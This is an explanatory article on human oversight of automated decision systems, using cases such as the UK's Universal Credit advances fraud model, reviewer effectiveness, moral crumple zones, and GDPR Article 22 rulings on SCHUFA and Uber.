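# Human oversight of deployed automated systems: how much scrutiny is needed, and who provides it

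## Automated decision systems and the people who oversee them

Human oversight of automated systems means that people watch a system in use, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. Public bodies and companies now use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a diagnosis, and laws often require a person to oversee it. Researchers and regulators disagree about how much that person can achieve, and about whether oversight should come from individual reviewers or from institutions such as auditors, regulators and courts.

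### One decision, from data to refusal

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance of up to its full amount. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion in total, or a little under £600 each on average. DWP uses a machine-learning model to pick out the requests most likely to be fraudulent.

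When someone asks for an advance on Universal Credit, a model used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model receives data from the claim in real time and was trained on the outcomes of past requests. If the score passes a set threshold, the request goes to a member of DWP's staff, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. The public doesn't know how often this happens because DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, its architecture and its training data under an exemption in freedom of information law.

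The DWP employee reviewing the request sees the claim and whatever evidence is available, but no risk score or recommendation, which many systems would show. Nobody tells the employee that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee cannot assume that every case in the queue is suspect. If the employee approves the request, the money typically arrives a day later than it would have without the check. If the employee declines it, the claimant can appeal in the ordinary way or make another request, and the underlying claim for Universal Credit continues separately.

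The provider is the organisation that builds a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. DWP is both, since it built its model without outside help, while a hospital that buys software for reading scans is only a deployer. The reviewer is the person who is responsible for checking the system's outputs and can, at least in principle, change them. The affected person, in DWP's case, is the claimant.

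Refusals of this kind are rare. In a letter to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, the department's most senior civil servant put the total at about 7,000 over three years, with a direct saving of less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). But even one wrong refusal matters a good deal to someone with rent due.

### Deciding and advising

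An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or produces the output on which those decisions are based. It need not involve artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes systems that run on fixed rules. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. In decision support, a system recommends or scores and a person formally decides.

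DWP says its model makes no automated decisions, because a person always decides on the requests it flags. This is a fair description of refusals, but DWP also compares the flagged requests with others that are "approved automatically". The model therefore flags suspicious requests for staff to decide and also helps most of the others go through without human review, except those that other fraud controls or the control sample send to a reviewer. Whether a system "decides" or "supports" can thus depend on which of its outputs one considers, although few claimants will object to automatic approval.

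The line between assisted and fully automated decisions also blurs when a person follows nearly every recommendation. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. In Spain an external audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If an officer accepts a rating mainly because a computer produced it, a tendency known as automation bias, removing the officer would change little. Some authors call this "quasi-automation". Where reviewers lean heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to treat the system as if it operated on its own. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly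 says in *Meaningful human involvement* that human involvement must be active and not a token gesture.

If a reviewer follows a system in 95% of cases, that is a reason to look closer, but it is not enough to establish whether the review is careful. Suppose the system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would override exactly those 50 outputs and follow the system in the other 95% of cases. A careless reviewer who overrode 50 outputs at random would have the same rate, but would correct only two or three errors and overturn about 47 sound decisions. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

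### In, on and over the loop

People who design oversight usually describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes the common positions.

A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. In the portal's example, software reads the documents in an application for social benefits, checks them against other records and drafts a decision, which an official then validates and signs. This gives the official a chance to catch any mistake, but it takes staff time on every case, including the many in which nothing is wrong.

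With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and steps in on exceptions. For instance, a bank's software blocks a suspicious transaction, and an analyst can then review and lift the block. One analyst can cover far more cases this way, but the customer's payment has already failed by the time anyone reviews it.

A person over the loop sets the rules, reviews the overall results and can suspend the system. The literature usually calls this "human in command", which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes as people determining the system's high-level functioning. DWP's analysts did this kind of work for a fairness assessment of the department's model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July 2025. They compared two rates for each group of claimants: how often the model rated the group's requests as high risk, and how often reviewers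 then refused those requests. When a group is flagged often, DWP takes an equally high refusal rate as a sign that the model is finding real fraud, while a low refusal rate suggests that it is flagging honest people.

| Group | Rate of high-risk ratings | Rate of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 35–44 (comparison group) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
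| UK nationals (comparison group) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65, the age group of the man in the example, at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, yet reviewers refused their flagged requests little more than half as often. It flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but their flagged requests were no more likely to be refused. A reviewer looking at a single case could not have discovered these disparities. DWP judged the concerns minimal and considered it reasonable to keep the model running, but decided to retrain it.

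The method counts a reviewer's refusal as proof that the request was fraudulent, so any mistakes or prejudices among the reviewers carry over into the standard used to judge the model. DWP also had enough data to run the comparison for only one legally protected characteristic, age, so it did not examine race, sex or disability.

Some systems run day to day with nobody in, on or over the loop. The portal datos.gob.es describes people as "out of the loop" in such cases and gives the example of software that adjusts a building's heating from sensor readings. It would limit this arrangement to narrow tasks with little effect on anyone's rights.

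The terms "in the loop" and "over the loop" are useful but ambiguous. *Principles into Practice*, a guide on the ethics of military AI, warns that many people who say "in the loop" never define which loop they mean. A deployer could truthfully apply either term to DWP's model. The reviewer of a single flagged request is in the loop. Across advances as a whole, however, most of the money goes out without a person approving each payment, and the closest human scrutiny of the overall pattern comes from analysts over the loop.

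### Oversight and the other safeguards

Oversight is one of several ways to keep a system in check, and people often treat them as the same. The table lists what each can do that the others cannot.

| Safeguard | When it happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | While the system is in use | A reviewer can stop a wrong output before it takes effect. |
| Testing before release | Before anyone depends on the system | Testers can keep a defective system from reaching anybody. |
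| Audit | At intervals, across many cases | Independent examiners can check the system and its reviewers together. |
| Appeal | After a decision, when the affected person objects | The affected person can supply facts missing from the file and have the outcome reversed. |
| Explanation | With the decision or on request | The affected person can learn the reasons and judge whether to object. |
| Regulation | Throughout | A public authority can force an unwilling organisation to change a system or switch it off. |

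Oversight and appeal may both end with an official rereading a file, but they differ in timing. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, distinguishes human review before a final decision, which happens whether or not the affected person knows about it, from review afterwards, which that person has to request. An appeal therefore depends on the person receiving an explanation. DWP's privacy policy tells claimants that the department may use artificial intelligence to process their data. But the reviewer does not know that a model picked out a claimant's request, which protects the claimant from a biased reviewer but also means the reviewer can hardly tell the claimant about the model's role.

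Several outside bodies have looked at the same model. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, examined value for money and reported estimated savings of £4.4 million in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens who live in the UK, followed up reports that the system might discriminate against certain nationalities. It sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, as it records in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). These questions would not come up in the review of a single file, but neither body could get an advance to a particular claimant before his rent was due.

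Checking a sample of cases can be either oversight or audit, depending on when it happens. The EDPS notes that deployers often resort to it when there are many cases, and that it comes too late for decisions already in force. People outside the sample may never learn that something went wrong with their case.

### How widely organisations use these systems

The US government publishes one of the fullest official counts of government AI use. In April 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released its latest inventory of federal AI uses. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of the 3,611 uses, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment.

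These totals are rough. They include many uses, such as summarising text, that decide nothing about anybody. They also omit some uses, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and lets agencies certify many off-the-shelf products without listing each one. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, that the rise probably came from both new uses and fuller reporting, and also from NASA, whose entries had jumped to 425. For oversight, the totals matter less than the wide variation FedScoop found in which uses agencies disclose as "high-impact", the label that obliges them to follow minimum risk-management practices.

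Medicine has a firmer count, because manufacturers need authorisation before they can sell a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, most of which read medical images. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives 1,451 for the year before. The FDA cautions on the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

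Counts of systems can also mislead about how many people the systems affect. In July 2025 the advances model was the only machine-learning model that DWP had in live service at scale. Yet it profiled around one million people in a year, according to *Suspicion by Design*, a critical study by the British civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch.

Before it had the model, DWP required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Now staff examine selected requests, analysts study the totals, and outside bodies investigate occasionally. Whether an arrangement like this is good enough depends on how closely people must watch an automated system and who should do it.

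## What oversight is for, and when it is meaningful

How closely someone should oversee a system depends on what the oversight is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do. They list nine possible roles. A person can correct a system's mistakes, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or answer for the results. A person can also slow the system down, help users deal with it, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or simply serve as proof that somebody did something about the risk. Many reviewers fill several of these roles at once.

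These roles require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them, but need not be able to change them. A reviewer who is only there to take the blame needs no power. The same official can therefore provide meaningful oversight for one purpose but not for another.

### When the system is better than the reviewer

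The purposes of oversight that matter most to people subject to a decision are correcting errors, showing respect, keeping someone responsible, allowing a challenge and slowing things down. A system that outperforms every available reviewer is a hard case for all five. Suppose a benefits system decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong, while the best reviewer, working alone, would get 60 wrong.

If she replaced every output with her own judgment, she would triple the number of mistakes. But she can override only the outputs that look wrong. If she catches half of the 20 errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 10 of the 980 sound decisions, or about 1%. In general, her review reduces the number of errors when 20*d* is greater than 980*f*, where *d* is the share of the system's errors that she catches and *f* is the share of its sound decisions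 that she overturns. The more accurate the system, the smaller *f* has to be.

Reviewers seem to find this difficult. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was the stronger partner and improved it when the AI was not.

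A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help if she has information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a transfusion has good reason not to rely on the estimate, even if the software is more accurate than she is for every ordinary patient.

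All this assumes that somebody has measured the system's accuracy. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without any human involvement were wrong. So were 44% of those that a person had reviewed, which is a very high error rate for checked work. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap between these rates doesn't cleanly measure how much the reviewers helped.

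Respect for the person judged depends less on accuracy. Some people argue that letting a machine decide an important matter treats a person as an object, and that having a human decide avoids this. In the benefits example, however, handing every decision to the reviewer would give 40 more claimants in each 1,000 the wrong answer, which hardly seems respectful to those 40. Crootof and colleagues prefer a weaker version, in which the human shows respect by doing something useful, such as taking account of a person's circumstances. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns of an undiagnosed illness or of siblings who need care at home. A reviewer could also listen to claimants and add missing facts to the file without taking over the decision.

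Keeping someone responsible is harder when the system is more accurate than the reviewer. A sensible reviewer will nearly always follow it, and she will have acted correctly even when it turns out to be wrong. Someone can still answer for the decision to use the system, for the accuracy figures behind that decision, and for limiting the system to the kinds of claim on which it was tested, but that person is rarely the one reading the files.

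Challenges work much better, because claimants screen out most of the sound decisions by not objecting to them, and those who do object bring new facts. Suppose that all 20 claimants with wrong decisions object, along with 60 who are disappointed by sound ones. A quarter of the files the reviewer sees now contain an error, compared with 2% before. If she still catches half of the errors, she can wrongly overturn up to 10 of the 60 sound decisions, or about 17%, before she does more harm than good.

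People affected by an automated decision need an explanation that gives them something to object to. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that a general account of how a system works may explain little about their own case. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, sets three tests of human involvement, which are whether people can contest a decision, whether anyone can control the system, and whether the reviewer has real authority.

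Slowing a system down can help even if the reviewers have no particular skill. Suppose a faulty update makes the benefits system refuse everyone, and staff take two days to notice. At 10,000 decisions a day, it would refuse 20,000 people. If reviewers had to sign each decision and could sign 500 a day, it would refuse 1,000. But this would delay decisions for nearly everyone else, on that day and every other. An automatic shutoff may give the same protection with less delay. Crootof and colleagues note that financial markets have tripwires that stop trading when algorithms behave unusually.

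### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They consider a reviewer effective at this if and only if four conditions hold. The reviewer must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be in charge of their own actions (self-control) and intend to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They use "effective" and "meaningful" interchangeably. The EDPS lists the same four conditions but calls the third one agency.

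In a hypothetical case, a council's software recommends stopping a man's housing benefit because it calculates that his income is too high. He has changed jobs, and the software has added his old wage to his new one. The reviewer should override the recommendation.

Suppose first that she lacks only the power to intervene. She notices the double count and clicks "disagree", but the payment stopped overnight and her click goes into a log that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. Similarly, when the UK's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

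In the next case, she has a working override, but her screen shows a single figure for the man's income, with no sign that it combines two wages. She approves the mistake even though she is alert, free to disagree and keen to get it right. She could have caught it without perfect knowledge of the software if the screen had shown both wages. Even then, seeing the recommendation first might have swayed her, because people tend to notice evidence that fits a conclusion they have already seen. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in September 2026, as Crick reports, that a reviewer should be independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

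Suppose she lacks only agency. She sees both wages, knows that the payment should continue and has a working button, but she doesn't dare press it because her manager has threatened to sack the next person who overrides the software. The EDPS treats this kind of fear as a matter of agency. Some managers of Polish job advisers did discourage or forbid overrides of a profiling system. Sterz and colleagues mostly mean other causes, such as lack of sleep or dull work. Those are harder to separate from a lack of information, since a reviewer who cannot concentrate will not take in what is on the screen.

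Finally, she sees the error and is free to correct it, but she lets it stand because her bonus depends on how much money the council saves. Staff on Robodebt, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, had targets that pushed them in a similar direction. A reviewer with bad intentions can be worse than no reviewer. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A conflict can also arise without malice, for instance if a company asks its hiring manager both to invite only the strongest candidates and to guard against unfairness. Well-designed jobs may encourage better intentions, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), but designers cannot guarantee them.

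Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, and that effectiveness is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In the first three versions of the housing case, the reviewer is not to blame for the mistake. In the last version she is entirely to blame, and the man still loses his benefit. A review process can therefore keep someone responsible without correcting any mistakes.

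*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated task, offers some support for the link between power and responsibility. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and had less to do with its crash, than participants who had a choice. People's sense of responsibility does not determine how responsible they are, but a reviewer who feels that her decisions change nothing may well stop checking carefully.

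Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how fully the four conditions must be met. A stop button may give an overseer enough power over a factory robot, while someone who oversees an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its advice and report problems to the provider.

### Control by people who are not in the room

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider everyone who designs, deploys or uses a system, not only the person at the screen. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and wanted to avoid a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

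Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It must also respond correctly when those facts change, so good results alone are not enough. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without fail. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud model could go wrong in the same way by responding to a claimant's age instead of to signs of dishonesty. DWP's figures for claimants aged 55 to 65 give reason to suspect this.

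The second condition, tracing, requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood the system and their own part in it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. With complex machines, someone else may have made the earlier choice. A pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they did their work badly, the responsibility may trace back to them.

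A simple rule that needs no reviewer is enough to show how the two accounts differ. A law might give pensioners an extra heating payment whenever the local temperature stays below freezing for a week. Software reads the weather data and makes the payments. A senior official understands how it works, has tested it against the law and has approved its use. A clerk watches the payments go out but cannot stop or change them.

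Sterz and colleagues would call the clerk's oversight ineffective because she has no causal power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could still regard the payments as under meaningful human control, despite her lack of power. The software meets their tracking condition because it responds to the legislators' reasons, which they expressly accept in place of the operator's. It meets their tracing condition because its behaviour traces back to the official. They describe these conditions only as necessary, so meeting both does not prove that control is meaningful.

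Both answers seem right, because the clerk adds nothing and the scheme's payments are under control without her. The council in the housing case could not excuse a powerless reviewer on the same grounds, because its software was not responding to the man's real income. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

### The careful reviewer who finds nothing

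The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, not a formality or a symbolic gesture. This excludes reviewers who approve everything without reading it. It is less clear whether the definition covers a reviewer who reads every file carefully for a year and never finds an error, since she has changed no decisions and therefore, under a literal reading, improved none.

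If the reviewer found nothing because she missed errors in the files, her work was a formality, however hard she tried. But she did exactly what a good reviewer should do if there were no errors to find. We cannot tell which happened from her record, just as we cannot from an override rate. If a system makes one error per 1,000 decisions on average, a batch of 1,000 files has a 37% chance of containing no errors.

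A better test is what she would have done if an output had been wrong. This applies the logic of tracking to the reviewer, who should override wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, even in cases that never came up. The EDPS leaves room for this reading. It also says the person must be "empowered and positioned to monitor the system in a substantive way", and it uses a separate word, "effective", for involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. On this reading, if she would have caught an error, her oversight was meaningful all year, but it would have become effective only when an error turned up.

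Deployers can test whether a reviewer who has found no mistakes in a year would have caught one. Some X-ray security scanners use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they spotted each one. A benefits office could similarly put invented files with known mistakes into the reviewer's queue. If she caught 45 out of 50, her year without a discovery would suggest that the system makes few mistakes, but if she caught only five, the office could conclude very little from that year. The invented mistakes would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody has found a real one yet.

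### Blame without control

A reviewer who had no chance of catching an error may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system bears the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

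One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but they were acting on wrong information from a badly designed control room.

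Elish thinks this goes beyond ordinary scapegoating, because the rules for a technology can make the human the only part able to fail. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after its automation handed control back to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be blamed.

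The person in this position can face severe consequences. In 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues describe how steering control had passed between two stations without either helmsman realising, because the on-screen notice was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

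Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer faced many lawsuits, and the press reported a computer error. Elish notes that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months studying the causes. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a dramatic accident, when people want a quick explanation.

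Much the same arrangement exists in office work, though dramatic accidents are rarer there. When a reviewer has two minutes for each file, the refusal carries her name but not the names of the people who set that limit. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* warns lawmakers against this kind of "scapegoating", since reviewers often cannot prevent the failures they might be held responsible for.

A reviewer without influence can also be useful to an organisation before anything goes wrong, because mentioning a human in the loop can make a system look safe. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when it is done without revealing the system's possible drawbacks. They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. They conclude that if no effect is evident, the claim is probably humanwashing.

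That demand is reasonable for anyone who advertises human review as a safeguard. It is slightly unfair to a careful reviewer of a nearly perfect system, who would fail the test until someone planted errors for her to find. The reviewers of Universal Credit advances do better on this test. Their refusal rates varied between age groups, so they cannot simply have been refusing every case the model flagged.

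Naming a responsible person still has a purpose. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the law holds people liable to compensate victims and deter others from causing harm, and that software can neither provide compensation nor be deterred. Compensation alone does not require a named individual, because a company can pay it. Deterrence is a stronger reason to name one, because someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to ask how the software works, insist on enough time, or refuse to sign. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because nobody can hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice.

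Accountability can also discourage the overrides it is meant to encourage. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must write a report whenever she disagrees with the system, but not when she agrees, may let an error pass to avoid explaining herself. A deployer could reduce that temptation by asking for a short reason either way.

It also matters who is named as responsible. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. That may be the reviewer for a single file, but for a pattern of bad decisions it is more likely to be the manager who chose the software, sets the workload and can switch the system off. Naming the manager does not excuse the reviewer, because several people can be responsible for the same harm. At Three Mile Island, this would have meant naming both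 the operators who shut off the pumps and the managers who ignored repeated problems with clogged filters.

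## Where the law draws the line between human and automated decisions

A company receives 500 applications for one job. Software scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants, but shows the recruiter only the top 20. She reads those 20 files carefully and invites six people to interview. The other 480 applicants get a rejection email. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence of this kind, in which the software draws up a shortlist and recruiters make the final decision from it.

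The company can fairly say that a person chose whom to interview, but it is much harder to say that a person rejected the 480 applicants. Their legal protection depends largely on whether a person made that decision.

### Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Levitina explains that this right works as a general prohibition, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

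The prohibition applies only to decisions about a person that no human meaningfully takes part in and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Ending a contract or refusing a statutory benefit has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects, so the 480 rejections probably qualify. The company can still score applicants and reject them, but the GDPR restricts rejecting them based on the score without meaningful human involvement.

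Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), a company may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

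The company would struggle to use any of these exceptions. Consent must be free, and an applicant who wants the job can't easily refuse. The company has a better case under the contract exception, because the EU data protection authorities accept in their guidelines on Article 22 that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. But this company has only 500, and the recruiter could read them all in about 42 hours at five minutes each.

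If the exceptions do not apply, the company's remaining defence is that the decisions were not solely automated, so what the reviewer actually contributed is decisive. The company has a reason to exaggerate that contribution, because human involvement can free it from some duties to inform people as well as from the prohibition. The GDPR requires deployers to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22 and to explain the logic involved. Levitina points out that a deployer that claims human involvement may decide it need not tell people anything, and people who do not know that software was used to judge them can hardly challenge the claim.

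### The tests for a real reviewer

According to the authorities' guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A deployer cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), tries to make these tests more concrete. It pays particular attention to information the software cannot use. Software might treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone only misplaced a comma, or misinterpret an address field left blank because the address is confidential for the person's protection. It might mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. A reviewer can correct such mistakes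 only if she is free to look beyond the software's data. If she is not, the decision may still count as solely automated.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on confidence. In another of the draft's examples, an interviewer thinks an applicant lacks leadership qualities, but software has given the applicant's cover letter a 9 for leadership. The interviewer may begin to doubt her judgment, since an impression from a conversation is harder to defend than a number. Financial interests can also weaken human review. The draft imagines an insurance claims firm that tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Even with plenty of information and formal power, its reviewers might offer policyholders little protection.

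These tests roughly match the first two conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, the power to make a difference and knowledge of the situation. The law is less specific about whether the reviewer is alert or wants to do the job well. Levitina criticises the GDPR for setting no quality requirements for human decision-makers, who have their own prejudices. She wants deployers to include reviewers' qualifications and performance in the impact assessments they already have to carry out. The Dutch draft acknowledges that reviewers can be biased, and that contacting someone for more information can itself burden that person.

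The recruiter passes these tests for the 20 people whose files she reads, as long as she is free to depart from the ranking. She has considered no data about the other 480, so she doesn't pass the tests for them, however competent she is and however carefully she reads the 20 files.

### When a score is already a decision

Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case (C-634/21) about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-reference agency.

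A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. On the score's effects, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

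The Court was worried that protection would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to the borrower under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Under the ruling, a credit-reference agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) for its scoring, even if every lender has a person sign the refusals.

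The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, while one that treats the score as a minor factor and often lends to people with low scores probably does not. The test is how much the score influences the decision, not how accurate it is. A loan officer who follows a highly accurate score in 99% of cases still draws strongly on it, even though her decisions may be sensible.

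If an outside firm scores 500 applicants and the employer looks only at the top 20, the employer draws strongly on the scores. The scoring firm might therefore be making automated decisions itself. This is less certain than it was for SCHUFA, which ran its own scoring business, because a software supplier may only be processing the data on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer would remain responsible.

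### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 arose from a complaint against Uber. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 French Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and the CNIL cooperated.

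The case covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. If a driver seemed to be committing fraud, for example by taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, the software temporarily deactivated the account. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers could not work through Uber without an account, so the effects were clearly significant.

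The Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had failed to inform drivers properly about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together.

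The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of complaints. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it equals about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, or 46% of the legal maximum. The same group of drivers had already prompted Dutch fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU.

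Uber disputes the finding and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to challenge suspensions, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a person reviewed these cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation of any kind. The Dutch authority, however, says that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

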